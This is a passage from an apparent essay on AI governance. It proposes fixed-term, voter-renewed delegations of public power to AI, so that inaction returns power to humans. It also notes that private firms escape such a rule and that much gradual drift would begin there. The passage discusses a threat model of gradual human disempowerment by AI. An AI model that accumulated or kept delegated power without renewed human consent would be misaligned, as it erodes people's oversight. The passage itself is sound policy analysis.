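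Countries could at least stop treating inaction as consent by setting a fixed term for every delegation of public power, including a full handover. Each delegation would expire unless voters renewed it, and the ballot would include an estimate of how much power all the delegations had transferred in total. At Puryear's party, a guest who does nothing has agreed, which is tolerable when only a cleaning bill is at stake. Under this rule, doing nothing would instead return the power to humans. If people kept renewing every delegation and could still run things themselves, Drift would become a slow version of Vote. The rule would not cover private firms, which can automate their own work without asking voters, and much of the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe would begin in those firms.
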